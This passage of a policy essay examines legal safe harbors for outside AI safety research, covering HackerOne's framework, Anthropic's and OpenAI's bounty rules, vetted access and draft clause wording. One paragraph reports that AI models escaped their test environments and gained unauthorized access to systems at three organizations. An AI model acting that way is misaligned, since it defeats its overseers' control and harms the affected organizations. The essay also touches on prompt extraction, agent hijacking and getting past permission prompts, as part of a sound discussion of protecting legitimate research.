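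Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had co-written the proposal, took it to US policymakers in June 2024. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief drew on the 2024 comparison, so it isn't independent evidence that nothing had changed. It added that many of these companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

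Another paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), dealt with how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne, the bug bounty company, cites it among the recommendations behind its safe harbor for AI research.

HackerOne (2026) launched that safe harbor on 20 January. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*) that the Justice Department's charging policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance. Without it, the company wanted industry to set its own standard.

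The framework is a standard statement that a company can adopt for AI systems it owns or controls. According to HackerOne, new programmes get its older safe harbor for security research by default, but must opt in to the AI version. A company that opts in receives a public badge and can't switch the AI version off without HackerOne's help.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith research to include testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This is wide enough to cover many tests of bias, and it omits "solely", the word that makes the copyright exemption so restrictive. But researchers must still use what they learn primarily to promote the safety or security of the system or its users.

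HackerOne's guidance also says a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. Neither rule appears in the statement. If the company and the researcher disagree, the guidance refers them to best practices but doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

The statement contains no technical safe harbor. A company that waives its terms for a researcher would contradict itself by suspending the researcher for breaking them, but it hasn't promised to keep the account open or to correct mistakes by automated filters.

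No U.S. federal bill appears to give AI researchers comparable protection. In legislation, "safe harbor" has more often meant protection for developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would limit developers' liability if they disclosed more about their systems, according to VentureBeat. A California bill, SB 813, would have given companies some protection from liability if they passed an independent certification, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). It did not pass in 2025, but its supporters planned another attempt.

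Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their most advanced models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill could lead to more outside testing, but registration would not obviously protect a researcher who wanted to examine Claude Code without an invitation.

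### What developers promise in late 2026

Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, but its policy of 7 May 2026 uses Anthropic's own safe harbor wording. The company promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The policy's entry for HackerOne's AI safe harbor is blank, though Anthropic may have adopted it elsewhere.

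The bounty covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code, including some of Claude Code's scaffolding. For example, Anthropic accepts reports of ways to run commands without triggering Claude Code's permission prompt, although it expects to close many as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope. Anthropic asks people to email reports of these to a separate address, but the policy doesn't clearly extend its legal promise to research on them.

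Anthropic also tells researchers not to disclose a vulnerability until they have written confirmation from the company, but it sets no deadline for that confirmation. Either the usual 90-day period in the 2024 proposal or the limit on delays in the EU's Code of Practice would give researchers more certainty.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which a malicious message makes someone else's agent leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds, such as those that produce dangerous biological information.

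The bounty also covers flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information, so a researcher who gets an agent to reveal its hidden system message might qualify for a reward. However, the invitation to report a leak doesn't permit the researcher to publish the leaked text.

A bounty's scope also does not establish what legal protection a researcher has. SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with additions. OpenAI's general disclosure policy welcomes good-faith hackers and refers them to the bounty rules, but makes no separate legal promise. It is unclear how far the wording OpenAI added in 2024 still protects academic safety research, especially since its current usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing".

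For the other five companies, the table relies on the 2024 comparison, so their policies may have changed.

| Developer | Protection for security research | Does it extend to safety faults? | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promise not to sue, with Anthropic judging good faith | Not clearly; jailbreaks and harmful output are outside the bounty | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Legal safe harbor | Academic safety research in 2024; the 2026 bounty covers some agent faults | January 2024 and March 2026 |
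| Meta | Promise not to sue, with Meta judging good faith | No, beyond privacy and security problems in Llama 2 | March 2024 |
| Google | Bug bounty; no legal safe harbor in the authors' table | No | March 2024 |
| Cohere | Permission for adversarial attacks, but no promise not to sue | Yes, if the tester reports harmful output | March 2024 |
| Inflection and Midjourney | None found | No | March 2024 |

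None of these promises clearly protects someone who unpacks a client to look for commercial bias. GitHub's promise covers security research, as does the one IBM (2025) published. Even for security research, the wording can matter. GitHub declares that research under its policy is "authorized" under the CFAA and the DMCA, whereas Anthropic only promises not to take legal action. GitHub's version gives a researcher more to cite if a prosecutor or another company gets involved.

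### Vetted access as an alternative

A developer can choose its testers in advance instead of protecting everyone who follows certain rules. Selected testers may get deeper access, such as to an unreleased model or one with fewer safeguards, which no company would offer to every customer. The developer can also check a tester's identity and security before granting access.

The drawback of company-run testing programmes is that the company decides who takes part and what they do. OpenAI commissions work from its own network of red teamers, some of whom may do as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic initially limited an earlier jailbreak bounty to invited participants. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped researchers get into its programmes, and that companies often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected.

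Access to models with advanced hacking abilities has followed the same pattern. In September 2026, OpenAI put such abilities behind a vetting programme called Daybreak Blue, and Google offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only to "trusted defenders" through its Fairwind Program. Google says it works with more than 650 partners, so access isn't necessarily rare. But *Policy Pulse* reports that neither company published its eligibility criteria, so an independent researcher can't tell whether applying is worthwhile or challenge a refusal against a published standard.

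A developer can also suspend outside testing. In July 2026, Anthropic's models escaped their test environments and gained unauthorized access to systems at three organizations. Anthropic then had good reason to pause outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, which it did for several weeks, and it paused its own cyber testing too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused some of its research over security concerns. Still, outside testers lost access just as the models' hacking abilities were increasing.

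Anthropic now requires outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to work in a hardened environment, with no internet access by default. This seems sensible for a model that might attack real systems, but it would make less sense as a condition for reading the system prompt of a product already on people's laptops.

A safe harbor of the kind Longpre and colleagues proposed covers released systems, so it would not have kept the July evaluations going. It would let people outside the vetting programmes examine the version customers use, including scaffolding that changes after release.

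### Objections to a safe harbor

A developer might worry that an attacker caught making malware would claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on the person's conduct, which a company or court could examine afterwards. An attacker who reported nothing, or used the results to harm someone, would not be protected, and the safe harbor would not make illegal conduct legal.

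This works well for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but less well for account bans, because a developer has to stop some misuse immediately. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Probably few of these belonged to researchers, but nobody could investigate the purpose behind each one. Advance registration makes the problem more manageable because the company only has to give special treatment to registered accounts that are flagged. If the danger was serious, the company could also suspend an account first, then review it quickly.

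Competitors are harder to deal with, because they can do genuine tests. HackerOne's definition addresses this by treating copying a system to create a competing product as a possible sign of bad faith. A rule about what testers do with their findings is better than a ban on testers who work for competitors, since AI companies often have the expertise to find each other's faults. But a developer may never learn how a competitor used a prompt obtained in testing, so the developer could reasonably demand more disclosure from a competitor than from a university.

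The privacy objection is strongest for tests on live services, where a successful attack might reveal another user's conversations. Researchers can largely resolve it by following the duties in the 2024 proposal.

Developers also have to read the reports that a safe harbor attracts. OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its first bug bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechTarget). Its 2026 safety bounty suggests that clear standards of evidence, such as the 50% reproduction rule, can make at least some of these reports practical to handle. Anthropic likewise asks for a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports written by AI.

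*Policy Pulse* argues that the work of checking reports now limits disclosure programmes more than researchers' goodwill does. It cites the maintainer of curl, a data transfer tool, who found that only one of five vulnerabilities identified by Anthropic's Mythos model was valid. Five reports are far too few to support the newsletter's "80% invalid rate at scale", and they concerned AI-generated findings in ordinary software. The burden may well be growing, but a company can promise not to sue researchers without promising to pay for or fix everything they report.

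Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal needed a fuller response to its critics and more evidence about its effects. Companies could provide some of that evidence by publishing how many registered researchers they flagged, suspended and reinstated.

### Applying HackerOne's clause to the five acts

HackerOne's statement is a useful test case because it is short and unusually broad. Suppose Anthropic adopted it for Claude Code, and an auditor wanted to know whether the agent favours some companies' products.

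| Act | Would the statement protect the auditor? |
|---|---|
| Reading the shipped program | Probably, if "AI system" includes the client |
| Logging one's own traffic | Probably |
| Modifying the client | Probably against a lawsuit, but the server might still reject the client |
| Prompting the system to disclose its instructions | Probably, unless the prompt counts as "sensitive data" |
| Publishing the findings | Unclear, especially for the full text of a prompt |

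The statement doesn't define "AI system". A developer could argue that the term means the model and its hosted service, not files on the auditor's laptop. The auditor could point out that HackerOne mentions reverse engineering only as a way to create a competing product, which implies that other reverse engineering may be acceptable.

For a modified client, the most useful part of the statement rules out legal action for "bypassing technological measures". It would prevent Anthropic from suing someone for bypassing the check that a client is genuine, as long as the client was in scope. Adopting the statement does not expand the list of systems a programme covers, so Anthropic would have to include Claude Code in that list.

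The clause is ambiguous about extracting a prompt. Commercial bias in an agent's instructions could be a "flaw", and a model that reveals those instructions has arguably produced an "unintended outcome". But the clause also lists "exfiltration of sensitive data" as a possible sign of bad faith, and a developer that keeps its prompt secret would probably consider it sensitive data.

The statement says nothing about publication. It protects research that the auditor reports to the company, but doesn't say when the auditor may tell anyone else. Nor does it clearly give up copyright or trade secret claims over a prompt quoted in a report. Wording along these lines would fill the gaps:

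1. "AI system" includes the client software we distribute, its system prompts, tool definitions, control loop, memory and permission checks, and any instructions our servers add.
2. Good-faith research includes unpacking and modifying that software, recording one's own traffic, and asking the system for its instructions, whether or not the researcher suspects a security flaw.
3. Our instructions to the model are not sensitive data under this policy. Login credentials and other people's data are.
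4. We will not bring copyright, trade secret or contract claims over a published report, including any prompt text it reproduces, if the researcher sent us the findings at least 90 days earlier.
5. We will not suspend accounts for this research, and will promptly restore any that our automated systems suspend.

Developers would probably resist the fourth paragraph most. Anthropic would give up little by accepting it for Claude Code's main prompt, which every user already receives. OpenEvidence would be unlikely to agree. A narrower version could cover only the passages needed to support a finding, but other researchers would then have less text to check the finding against.

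A developer could also promise not to sue researchers who share their extraction tools with people checking their work. The Copyright Office cannot exempt this sharing, but a copyright owner can choose not to enforce its rights.

Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it. If a bank builds a customer service agent on Anthropic's model, the bank may own the system prompt while Anthropic controls the model and its filters. An auditor would need a promise from both companies, and perhaps from the suppliers of any outside tools the agent uses.
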